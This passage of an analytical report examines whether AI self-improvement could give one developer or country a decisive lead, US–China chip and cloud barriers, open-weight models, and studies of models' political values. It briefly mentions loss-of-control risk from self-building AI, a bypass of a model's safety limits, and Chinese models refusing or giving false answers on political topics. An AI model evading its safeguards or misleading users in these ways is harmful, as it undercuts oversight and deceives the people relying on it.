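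An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the gain had reached only twofold before the last four points and then doubled to fourfold, each of those four points would have raised it by 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. In the METR note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

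The calculation nevertheless helps to identify the point in dispute, which is how much extra research a slightly better model does. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same report for evidence that software progress would not have sustained itself without extra feedback. These claims can both be true. Developers could narrow the uncertainty by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI assistance, but they have published very little.

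### What developers' records and outside tests show

Much of the direct evidence comes from Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself* treats AI that can fully build its own successor as a possible future development and warns that such AI might increase the risk of losing control. Cunningham and colleagues take two figures from Anthropic's piece. The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared its researchers' decisions with its models' and found that Mythos Preview's were better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025.

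Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since AI writes long programs easily and a good idea may take only a few lines. The comparison of decisions is a better measure. But even when a model makes the better choice in two cases out of three, the experiments that follow still take time, and if they take up most of the time, better choices speed up research only a little.

METR had access to non-public data for a report on Anthropic that came out after Naam's article. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR confirmed that Anthropic's progress accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, writes that Anthropic has acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025.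 If both describe the same acceleration, it would account for half of Anthropic's current progress, and AI's help would account for 80 percent of that half, or about 40 percent of the total.

This is the best evidence so far for a loop strong enough to matter, and it bears directly on rivalry because it concerns one company. But the 80 percent is a guess, and the company measures progress on an internal index that outsiders cannot check. A single doubling of pace is also only a one-off speed-up unless the pace keeps rising.

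Naam saw no acceleration in the public data. He argued that OpenAI's own figures showed AI automating only short pieces of research, and that each further gain would take exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Noahpinion also summarizes, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. He notes that Epoch dates the faster trend in its index to early 2024. Coding agents arrived about a year later, so they cannot have started it.

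OpenAI's spending on coding agents suggests that its researchers find them useful. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of these agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, mostly after July. He guesses that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's researchers had the model more than a month before its customers did, which is the kind of private head start that Korinek and Vipra had in mind. The chart doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's research went.

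METR, an outside group, got less encouraging results when it tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Contributors have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that a further 1 percent speed-up takes people about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, with most of that time spent on ideas that fail. It let the models try to improve on the March 2026 record with up to $10,000 to spend, enough to pay people for a speed-up of about 4 percent. The Decoder reported that the models made only small contributions.

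Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that quickly picks the apples within its reach, after which the owner needs either a taller robot or a person. The speedrun is a harsh test because people had already been improving it for two years. A developer's private code may have far more easy improvements left. But these give the developer a burst of progress and then no more until a better model arrives.

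The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI that can improve AI is coming soon. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and says that one has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He expects similar progress in AI research because it also rewards persistence with many small problems. The main difference is that results in AI research can be harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof in minutes, but testing whether a new training method works at full scale may take months and a large share of a company's chips.

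### A burst in one field, or a lead in everything

An acceleration may stop early if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI nearly eliminates the computing power needed for one but can't improve the other. The total falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and consider them likely, since AI is better at tasks whose results are easy to check.

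A developer's models might also improve quickly in programming and mathematics, which are enough for AI to keep improving AI, but slowly at work where feedback is slow or hard to define. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce general superintelligence, because general ability requires slow deployment in the real world.

This would limit the damage to a trailing developer, which could fall far behind in software and still sell a competitive assistant to hospitals or law firms. Governments would be less reassured, because breaking into computer systems is also a programming task with quick feedback, and a lead in a few narrow skills might matter more for power than a lead in everything else.

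### From a lead in capability to control

Drexel (2026) argues in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that neither the United States nor China is likely to gain a lead large and lasting enough for hegemony. His main evidence is that Chinese laboratories usually trail American ones by months while spending a fraction as much. He accepts that a takeoff, in which AI improves itself faster than people could improve it, would be an exception, but says even many optimistic researchers increasingly doubt that one will happen.

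A steady gap in months rules out a breakaway only if growth is exponential or slower. In the hyperbolic example, the follower falls no further behind in time, yet ends with a fifth of the leader's capability. Drexel's case therefore depends on his doubts about a takeoff, and the record of fast following adds little to it.

Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a paper for the Asia Society, that even a real lead may be lost before anyone can use it. The American military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for its most sensitive work. Graylin cites reports that it planned recent operations in Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 20 months old. He puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months, while Epoch's average in January was seven. On either figure, a rival could catch up before the military approved a model.

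A government in a hurry could waive its own approval process, however, and some uses need no approval. A developer can use a new model for its own research the day it is ready. Using it for hacking would take little longer, but equipping an army or retooling factories takes years, however capable the model is. A developer with a shorter lead would therefore have fewer ways to use that lead to gain control.

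Graylin also argues that a leader could exploit a brief lead over China only by launching an all-out attack with an untested system, and that the response would devastate both sides. A decisive strategic advantage would require a way to prevent that response, such as disabling the other side's nuclear weapons before it could fire them. Nobody has shown that AI could do this, but rivals would have to judge whether it could, with little information and perhaps little time.

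Rival states might intervene before one developer got out of reach. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking its data centres, and that this threat could deter such bids. The threat works only if states notice in time that a rival's AI progress is accelerating, and although large data centres are hard to hide, what happens inside them is easier to conceal.

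A group might also take control of its own country first. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid technological change could temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to capture institutions before regulators and legislatures adapted. Foreign missiles would not prevent this. A company or faction that used a six-month lead to take over its own government could then use the state's resources to compete abroad.

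Whether rivals notice depends partly on whether the leader releases its best model. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company that keeps its strongest system for its own research. China steals the company's model weights, and at the story's turning point the leading Chinese developer is about two months behind. *AI 2027* treats a two-month lead as serious because research is moving so fast. The scenario isn't evidence, but it closely follows the hyperbolic example, and its outcome depends just as heavily on the assumed speed of research.

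Public releases can also give a wrong measure of the gap between developers when models are kept secret. Suppose a leader uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a follower releases an equally good one four months after that. The public gap is four months, but the real gap is eight if the follower released its model as soon as it was ready.

But keeping the best model private is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second loop, in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips and data. A developer that withholds its best model weakens this loop to strengthen the research loop. If it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to suppliers, it can't do so for long unless investors or a government will pay.

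Graylin doubts that secrecy would last anyway. He cites reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the accidental leak of the source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither is as serious as the theft of a model's weights, because someone with access can use a model but can't modify it or run a copy, and a tool's source code doesn't include the model behind it. His better example is that OpenAI needed no leak or theft to match Mythos on new tests of cybersecurity skill with GPT-5.5, a model anyone could use.

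A leader can also choose to give up part of its advantage. According to Noahpinion, much of the argument in San Francisco by autumn 2026 was over whether to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow or pause AI progress to prevent runaway self-improvement. If a leader that is four months ahead stops for one month while its rival continues, its lead falls to three months. On the exponential path, its advantage falls from 2 to about 1.7. On the hyperbolic path, if it stops one month from its limit, its advantage falls from 5 to 4. If both stop, its advantage stays the same, which is one reason a leader might prefer a joint pause.

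The effect also depends on what the company stops doing, because followers gain time to catch up only if it halts training or internal use. When OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers lost a product and its rivals lost a model they might have distilled. If a company withholds a model but still uses it for research, its lead may grow even though the public sees a delay.

Governments and local opposition can force delays on AI companies. The Economist, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, counted at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled because of local resistance in the first three months of 2026. If algorithms do need more chips to be useful, such cancellations could slow an American leader more than its own safety policy does, and they would not slow a Chinese rival.

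## Whether national borders keep the market divided

A developer could be far ahead of its American rivals and still have almost no customers in China, because governments and companies on both sides have put up barriers between the two ecosystems. Some of these barriers can make a single global winner less likely. China keeps its public from using ChatGPT, for example, which preserves a separate market that a Chinese company can win. US restrictions that keep Chinese developers from buying the best chips can have the opposite effect, because they weaken competitors. If the restrictions succeeded completely, China would have no comparable model to sell, and an American system would be more likely to win everywhere outside China.

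### Chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In autumn 2026 US rules let Nvidia sell vetted Chinese companies its H200 and H20 chips, from its older Hopper generation, but not its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the third quarter. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping Hopper products to China, though US rules still allowed it, but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

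Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not buy. As controls tightened in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there sold computing time to customers in China, which American rules appeared to allow.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to end this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. To get a chip's score, one multiplies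 its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 carries out about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

and the limit is 12,000,000 / 15,800, or about 760 chips. TechCrunch's estimate was 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

That is still enough to train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. With 760 chips, the same run would take about five months. A company under the limit could therefore train a model like V3, which came out in December 2024, but it would need far more chips to compete with today's best models. The limit applies to each data centre, or to each group of linked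 data centres that share work, so a company might be able to rent several hundred chips in each of many unconnected ones. That arrangement would suit answering customers' requests much better than training a large model.

Nobody yet knows how well the rule will hold. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule may be open to legal challenge because, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. WilmerHale also sees signs of a split inside the government, because BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to act.

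Earlier controls leaked. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. Smuggling or renting could explain this. But leaky controls can still hold the other side back. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a comparison of the American and Chinese industries, concludes that the controls keep China's total computing power for AI substantially below America's. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China".

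### Cloud services and models

Google, Microsoft and Amazon have more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation. In mainland China, however, foreign cloud companies have to work through local partners. 21Vianet operates Microsoft's Azure there, and two other Chinese companies operate Amazon's cloud. This arrangement, together with rules on keeping data inside the country, keeps the Chinese part of an American cloud largely separate from the rest.

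Chinese regulations and American company policies both restrict access to American AI models in China. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a developer to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. OpenAI blocked access to its developer services from China in July 2024. Anthropic went further in September 2025, cutting off companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by Chinese companies. If China repealed its rules, OpenAI would still have to change its own policy before people there could use its services.

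These barriers work well against ordinary consumers but less well against companies with a strong reason to get around them. If Anthropic's allegations are accurate, Moonshot used fraudulent accounts to send Claude millions of requests despite Anthropic's regional restrictions. China's rules also do not cover companies that use a model only internally. Such a company can download an American open-weight model and adapt it, as DeepSeek did when it built some of its small models on Meta's Llama.

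The United States restricts Chinese models through procurement rules rather than a general ban. On October 20, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems. The order also covers tools other companies have built on DeepSeek's open code, and government suppliers must keep DeepSeek out of their own systems, according to the law firm Steptoe in *Sanctions Update* (2026). A software company that hopes to sell to the government therefore has a reason to avoid DeepSeek in all its work, while other companies can keep using it.

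Sanctions may similarly discourage companies before any ban exists. On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, a start-up whose founder had stolen AI trade secrets from Google, and MiraclePlus, a Chinese venture firm it accused of financing the start-up. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The case concerned stolen documents rather than a model release, but Steptoe mentions calls in the summer for sanctions on Chinese open-weight models. A cautious company might avoid building on a model that could become illegal to use.

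### Applications and standards

A company can sell the same product in two countries while the AI inside it follows different rules. Apple has agreed to restrictions set by the Chinese authorities to launch AI features on iPhones in China, according to a Bloomberg report that the Ukrainian agency UNN summarised in October 2026 alongside *The United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese company* (2026).

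Technical standards divide the market least at present, though they could matter more as AI spreads to machines. Rhodium Group describes a Chinese strategy of developing a technology at home, showing that it works, then using that success to shape world standards in favour of Chinese companies. China is applying this strategy to the wireless networks that will connect factory robots and vehicles. Rhodium Group wants the United States and its partners to respond with shared security standards that would keep Chinese equipment out of their networks. If they do, countries that buy Chinese machines may find Chinese AI easier to use with them, while American models remain easier to use elsewhere.

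### How open-weight models cross the border

Almost all these barriers depend on a continuing relationship between a supplier and a customer. A government can forbid the sale of a chip or cancel a contract, and a developer can close an account. With an open-weight model there may be nothing to cut off, because the customer already has a copy.

The difference became obvious in 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and suspended it for all users within days. According to Rhodium Group, someone had found a way round the model's safety limits, which led to a shutdown under export controls. A company that had built its product on Fable 5 lost access, while one that had downloaded Qwen could have kept running it whatever Washington, Beijing or Alibaba decided.

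American companies do use Chinese models, but public evidence of how much money they save is poor. Airbnb is the best-documented case. CSIS reports that it relies on Qwen for customer service. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company used Qwen a lot because it was good, fast and cheap, but he gave no figure for the savings. The investor Cynthia Zhang told Yicai Global that the legal AI company Harvey and the agent company Genspark are building their own models on Chinese ones to depend less on closed suppliers. She gave no savings figure either, and her venture capital firm invests in AI, so her account is weaker evidence than a statement from the companies.

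Prices allow a rough estimate. If a company moves a share s of its work to a model that costs a fraction p as much, it saves

s × (1 − p)

of its original bill. Rhodium Group finds that companies increasingly keep the most complex work on frontier models and move routine tasks to cheap open-weight ones. At the upper end of UBS's range for Chinese prices, p is 0.2, so a company that moved 60 percent of its work would save 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent. It would then have to subtract the cost of testing the new model and of any engineers it hired to run it. For a small company this could exceed the savings.

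A downloaded model also becomes outdated. A copy that is seven months behind the frontier today will be 19 months behind in a year if its developer releases nothing more. Customers who want to stay close to the frontier therefore still depend on the developer and on Beijing's willingness to allow new releases. Rhodium Group expects China to have models with Mythos's hacking skills within months, which could make its government more inclined to regulate them. If Beijing banned new releases, customers could keep their existing copies, but those copies would gradually lose value.

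Open weights make the third condition easier to satisfy because the same Chinese model can run in San Francisco, Nairobi and Shanghai, which no closed American model can legally do. But they also make it harder to satisfy because each user can modify their copy, as the many derivatives of Qwen show. A model that spreads this way may become a common ancestor of many systems rather than a single system that anyone controls.

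### Countries outside both blocs

Lee predicted in 2018 that some countries might have "no choice but to become a vassal state" of the United States or China (quoted in Chavez, 2023). Chavez, a former Google policy executive, disputed this in *Vassals vs. Rivals*, pointing out that Britain, France, India and the United Arab Emirates were all trying to compete, though he thought poorer countries might still become dependent. Since then, open-weight models have given poorer countries a cheaper option.

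Chinese models appeal mainly because they are cheap, and they are easier to accept because users can choose where to host them. A ministry that would never send its citizens' records to a server in Hangzhou can run a Chinese model in its own data centre or on servers rented from an American cloud company. Rhodium Group thinks this especially appeals in places with little locally controlled computing power, which is most of the world.

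The United States offers AI technology to other countries as a complete package. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for groups of companies to propose exports combining chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, with help from federal lenders. A government that accepts gets technology that works together, but Washington can later order the supplier to stop providing it. Rhodium Group cites as an example of hubris the assumption that governments will readily trade sovereignty for American technology.

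The new chip rule works against this programme. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are natural customers for American AI, but exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any of them unless the buyer is American-owned. An American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia if it meets reporting requirements, while a Malaysian company has to wait for US government approval. The rule may reduce smuggling. It also gives the Malaysian company a reason to look for another supplier, although China has few advanced chips to spare.

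China offers networks and devices as well as models, and it supports the offer with diplomacy. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which China suggested basing in Shanghai. But China needs foreign customers as much as they need its technology. Rhodium Group believes that if enough rich countries close their markets, the factories that make Chinese products cheap will have more capacity than they can use.

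Some governments would rather have a model of their own, an aim known as sovereign AI. This usually makes a country independent at one layer of the technology but leaves it dependent at another. Chavez reports that the United Arab Emirates trained its Falcon model on Amazon's cloud. Switzerland's public universities trained Apertus, an open model released in 2025, on Nvidia chips, and Singapore's national programme is building on Qwen. All three countries can adapt their models to local languages and laws without asking a foreign developer, but none could build the next version if the United States cut off their supply of chips.

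Using several suppliers is cheaper than building a model and protects against some of the same risks. If each of two suppliers independently has a 5 percent chance of cutting a country off in a given year, the chance of losing both that year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. With two American suppliers, the risk could be close to 5 percent, because a single order from Washington might stop both. A country that pairs an American service with a downloaded Chinese model is better protected, and it also makes a world monopoly harder to achieve.

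### DeepSeek in Africa

Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Its share of use in countries such as Ethiopia and Zimbabwe was between a tenth and a fifth. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, which matters where a $20 monthly subscription is a large part of a salary. Microsoft also credited promotion through partners such as Huawei, which has built much of the continent's telephone network.

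DeepSeek did far better in places that American companies do not serve. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share at 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. DeepSeek's price was the same everywhere, which suggests that the absence of American suppliers helped it more than price did. These governments are also on better terms with Beijing than with Washington, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the figures suggest that regional bans can hand markets to the other bloc.

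The African figures so far do not fit Lee's forecast that Chinese companies would win most of the developing world. But they come from a company that sells competing services, and an estimate of chatbot use can easily miss copies of DeepSeek's models that run inside other products. Adoption data are unreliable even for the two largest markets. CSIS compares a 2024 survey, in which 83 percent of Chinese organisations and 65 percent of American ones used generative AI, with a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China and 26.3 percent in the United States used AI. Both results could be right, because one counts organisations and the other counts people.

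### What search engines and Android predict

Google closed its search engine in mainland China in 2010, after a hacking attack and a dispute over censorship. Baidu became the leading search engine there, while Google kept about nine-tenths of searches in the rest of the world. If AI follows this pattern, one company will dominate outside China and another inside it, and the division could last for decades. Such a division can also have causes other than politics. South Korea never blocked Google, yet the local company Naver, which built its service around Korean-language content, has remained a serious rival.

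The comparison with search fails in an important respect, because nobody could download Google's search engine and run it themselves. A foreign company that wanted Google's results had to deal with Google, and Baidu never became a significant competitor abroad. Chinese AI models can be downloaded, and they are already running on American servers. Outside China, search also settled into a near-monopoly, while the AI market still has several strong competitors.

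Google publishes the core code of Android, its phone operating system, for anyone to use but keeps its app store, maps and other services under its own control. Chinese manufacturers use this code without Google's services and add Chinese app stores that follow Chinese rules. If AI followed the same pattern, rival blocs would share an open model, but each would have its own services and rules. Most of the money would probably go to whoever provided the services.

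Huawei's experience shows how a government can divide such a system. In 2019 the United States put the company on a trade blacklist, which stopped Google from supplying its services for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use Android's core, but few Europeans wanted a phone without Google's app store, and Huawei's sales outside China collapsed. It has since developed an operating system that uses none of Android's code. A company that runs Qwen is in a stronger position than Huawei was, because it needs no app store from Alibaba and its software will usually work with another language model after some testing.

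Android is an especially poor guide to how a shared AI model would spread values. China could adopt Android's core without importing American views because that code doesn't express a position on subjects such as Taiwan. A language model learns in training what to say and what to refuse, and every copy keeps that behavior unless someone trains it out. Countries could therefore run separate services on the same open model and still share more of one country's values than Android users do.

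### Whether governments could create a single system

A single system could also come from a political decision. The United States or China could merge its leading laboratories, as China's government does in *AI 2027* when its developers fall behind. The commission that published Luong's paper recommended in November 2024 that Congress fund a programme to develop general AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

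A merger would end competition inside one country, but its effect on the race between the two countries is less clear. If five equal laboratories pooled their computing power for one training run, the model's error would fall by only about 8 percent, according to Kaplan and colleagues' formula, and the country would have one research plan instead of five. Pooling would help more if research depended on a few very large experiments, or if secrecy mattered more than variety. The rival government would probably respond with a merger of its own, and the world would then have two systems instead of several.

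A joint international project is the only route by which the two powers would choose to share one system. The nearest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body own or control all dangerous atomic activity. The United States would have kept its bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union rejected that sequence and tested its own bomb three years later. An AI project would face the same problem of who gives up its advantage first, and inspectors would find a training run much harder to recognise than a uranium plant. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump told the APEC summit in November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

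### What the US–China dialogue has produced

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's version of the announcement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which prints both versions.

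Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington's aims for the dialogue were to share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. These aims would not merge the two countries' AI development or open either market to the other's companies.

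Afterwards Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites Xinhua, China's state news agency, which reported that Xi called more generally for the two countries to keep AI under human control. VOA reports that the military understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House published a commitment by Xi and President Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of military action, but it is harder to hold either country to it without a written statement.

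Trump also said that he and Xi favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis". When asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). By early December neither government had announced a shared safety test, a right to inspect the other's laboratories or a limit on training.

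Meanwhile, both countries kept adding barriers. The chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign ministry had already called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that Beijing put export controls on certain advanced robots and their parts on November 30, and that Washington warned American companies hours later about the risks of doing business in China. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

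## How to measure the values an AI model carries

Researchers infer a model's political and moral leanings from what it writes, because nobody can yet read them from its weights. Here, a model's "values" are its tendencies to favour some answers over others. These tendencies may not be consistent, and the same model can look left-wing or centrist, censored or frank, depending on the test.

### Surveys designed for people

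Researchers can compare a model directly with a population by giving both the same survey. For *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Haslett, Huang and colleagues gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity, and respondents rate how well each one describes them. The second consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are ever justifiable. The researchers gave each model each survey 20 times and averaged the answers. They compared the results with answers from about 500 people in each country for the moral questionnaire, and from 2,808 Chinese people and 2,357 Americans for the values survey.

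The researchers subtracted each respondent's average rating from their answers, then used cosine similarity to measure how alike two sets of answers were. Suppose one person rates care, loyalty and purity at 5, 3 and 1, and another rates them at 4, 3 and 2. Subtracting each person's average of 3 gives (2, 0, −2) and (1, 0, −1). These point in the same direction, so the similarity is 1, the highest possible score. The method therefore compares respondents' priorities but ignores how strict they are. A model that condemned almost everything could match a person who tolerated almost everything, provided they ranked the actions in the same way.

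All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the values survey, a model's answers were on average about 0.30 less similar to a Chinese respondent's than to an American's. This gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model it was a Chinese national, made little difference.

A few subjects account for much of the gap. On the moral questionnaire, leaving out the statements about care would shrink it by about a third, because Americans and the models rated care very highly while the Chinese participants gave it only average ratings. On the values survey, the models, like Americans, were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex and objected more strongly to corporal punishment.

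The main weakness is the choice of questions. The World Values Survey has no Chinese answers to its questions on political regimes, so Haslett and colleagues could not include those questions. Their result is therefore mostly about private morality, and a model's answers could match Americans' on divorce but still support the view that courts should obey the ruling party. The moral questionnaire also separates the two countries poorly. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people, although the models' tilt towards Americans was much stronger.

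### Descriptions of political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tried to test models in a way closer to normal use than asking a chatbot to rate its own loyalty from 1 to 5. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, using prompts as simple as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", in each of the six official United Nations languages that a model supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from very negative to very positive. They also tagged each person with positions, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it, so they could average the ratings by position.

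Models from Western companies rated people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively favourably, while Chinese models rated critics of China particularly harshly. Buyl and colleagues also compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The people the American models rated much more highly were mainly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models rated much more highly were mainly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

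That comparison changes the country and the language together, so it can't separate their effects. Language matters, because prompts in English, French and Spanish produced warmer descriptions of human rights advocates than prompts in the other three languages did. Models from the same country also varied. The American models differed on progressive values, and the Chinese models for foreign users differed from those for domestic users.

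The study's title is stronger than its evidence, which links ratings to regions but doesn't measure what any developer believes. Companies in one country also share laws, customers and sources of text, which could explain the regional differences. Each model also judged its own description, so a model that regards "convicted of subversion" as a neutral fact may rate a hostile description as neutral. Using one separate model, or human readers, to rate all the descriptions would put the ratings on the same scale.

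### Refusals, omissions and false answers

Some political differences between models are in what they won't say. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They drew the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually.

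When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even excluding refusals. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range, at about 8 percent.

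The inaccurate answers took several forms. One model rejected the question, claiming there was no official information that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Another described internet regulation without mentioning the system that blocks foreign websites. A third wrote that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, was a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

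Chinese models could refuse more often merely because they are weaker or more cautious in general. Pan and Xu checked this with 30 less sensitive questions from the same list, and the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was much smaller. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Both results fit the idea that companies censor to comply with the rules. But the second depends on a single model, and Pan and Xu warn that their study can't establish the cause.

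Pan and Xu picked topics they expected to be censored, so the percentages do not describe everyday use. Repeating each question 100 times gives a precise result for this list but adds no new topics. The evidence is also ageing, because they wrote the questions in June 2023 and DeepSeek was the only Chinese model they tested in 2025.

Omissions are harder to count than refusals, because an answer that leaves something out can still look complete. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, from the newsletter underreportedchina, describes an Estonian test in which DeepSeek, when asked about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine, acknowledged international concern in vague terms and added that China had consistently supported peace. In another test, Kimi answered a request for programmes to preserve Uyghur culture by recommending one with links to Hong Kong and mainland China.

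The China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, counted complete answers instead. DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers to 52 percent of sensitive questions in Chinese, but the original R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, did so for only 30 percent. The May 2025 update of R1 relied more on set phrases that resembled party officials' statements. It might therefore have done better on a test that counted only refusals, while telling users less.

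### One question, two scores

A question about Liu Xiaobo shows how much a model's score depends on the method. In the table below, the answer about a Japanese scientist is real and the others are invented. The scores follow from the two studies' rules.

| Answer about Liu Xiaobo | Pan and Xu's method | Buyl and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't discuss this subject." | Refusal | No description to rate |
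| He is a Japanese scientist. | Completely inaccurate | Fails the check against Wikipedia |
| He was a writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison for demanding political reform. | Accurate | Neutral or positive |
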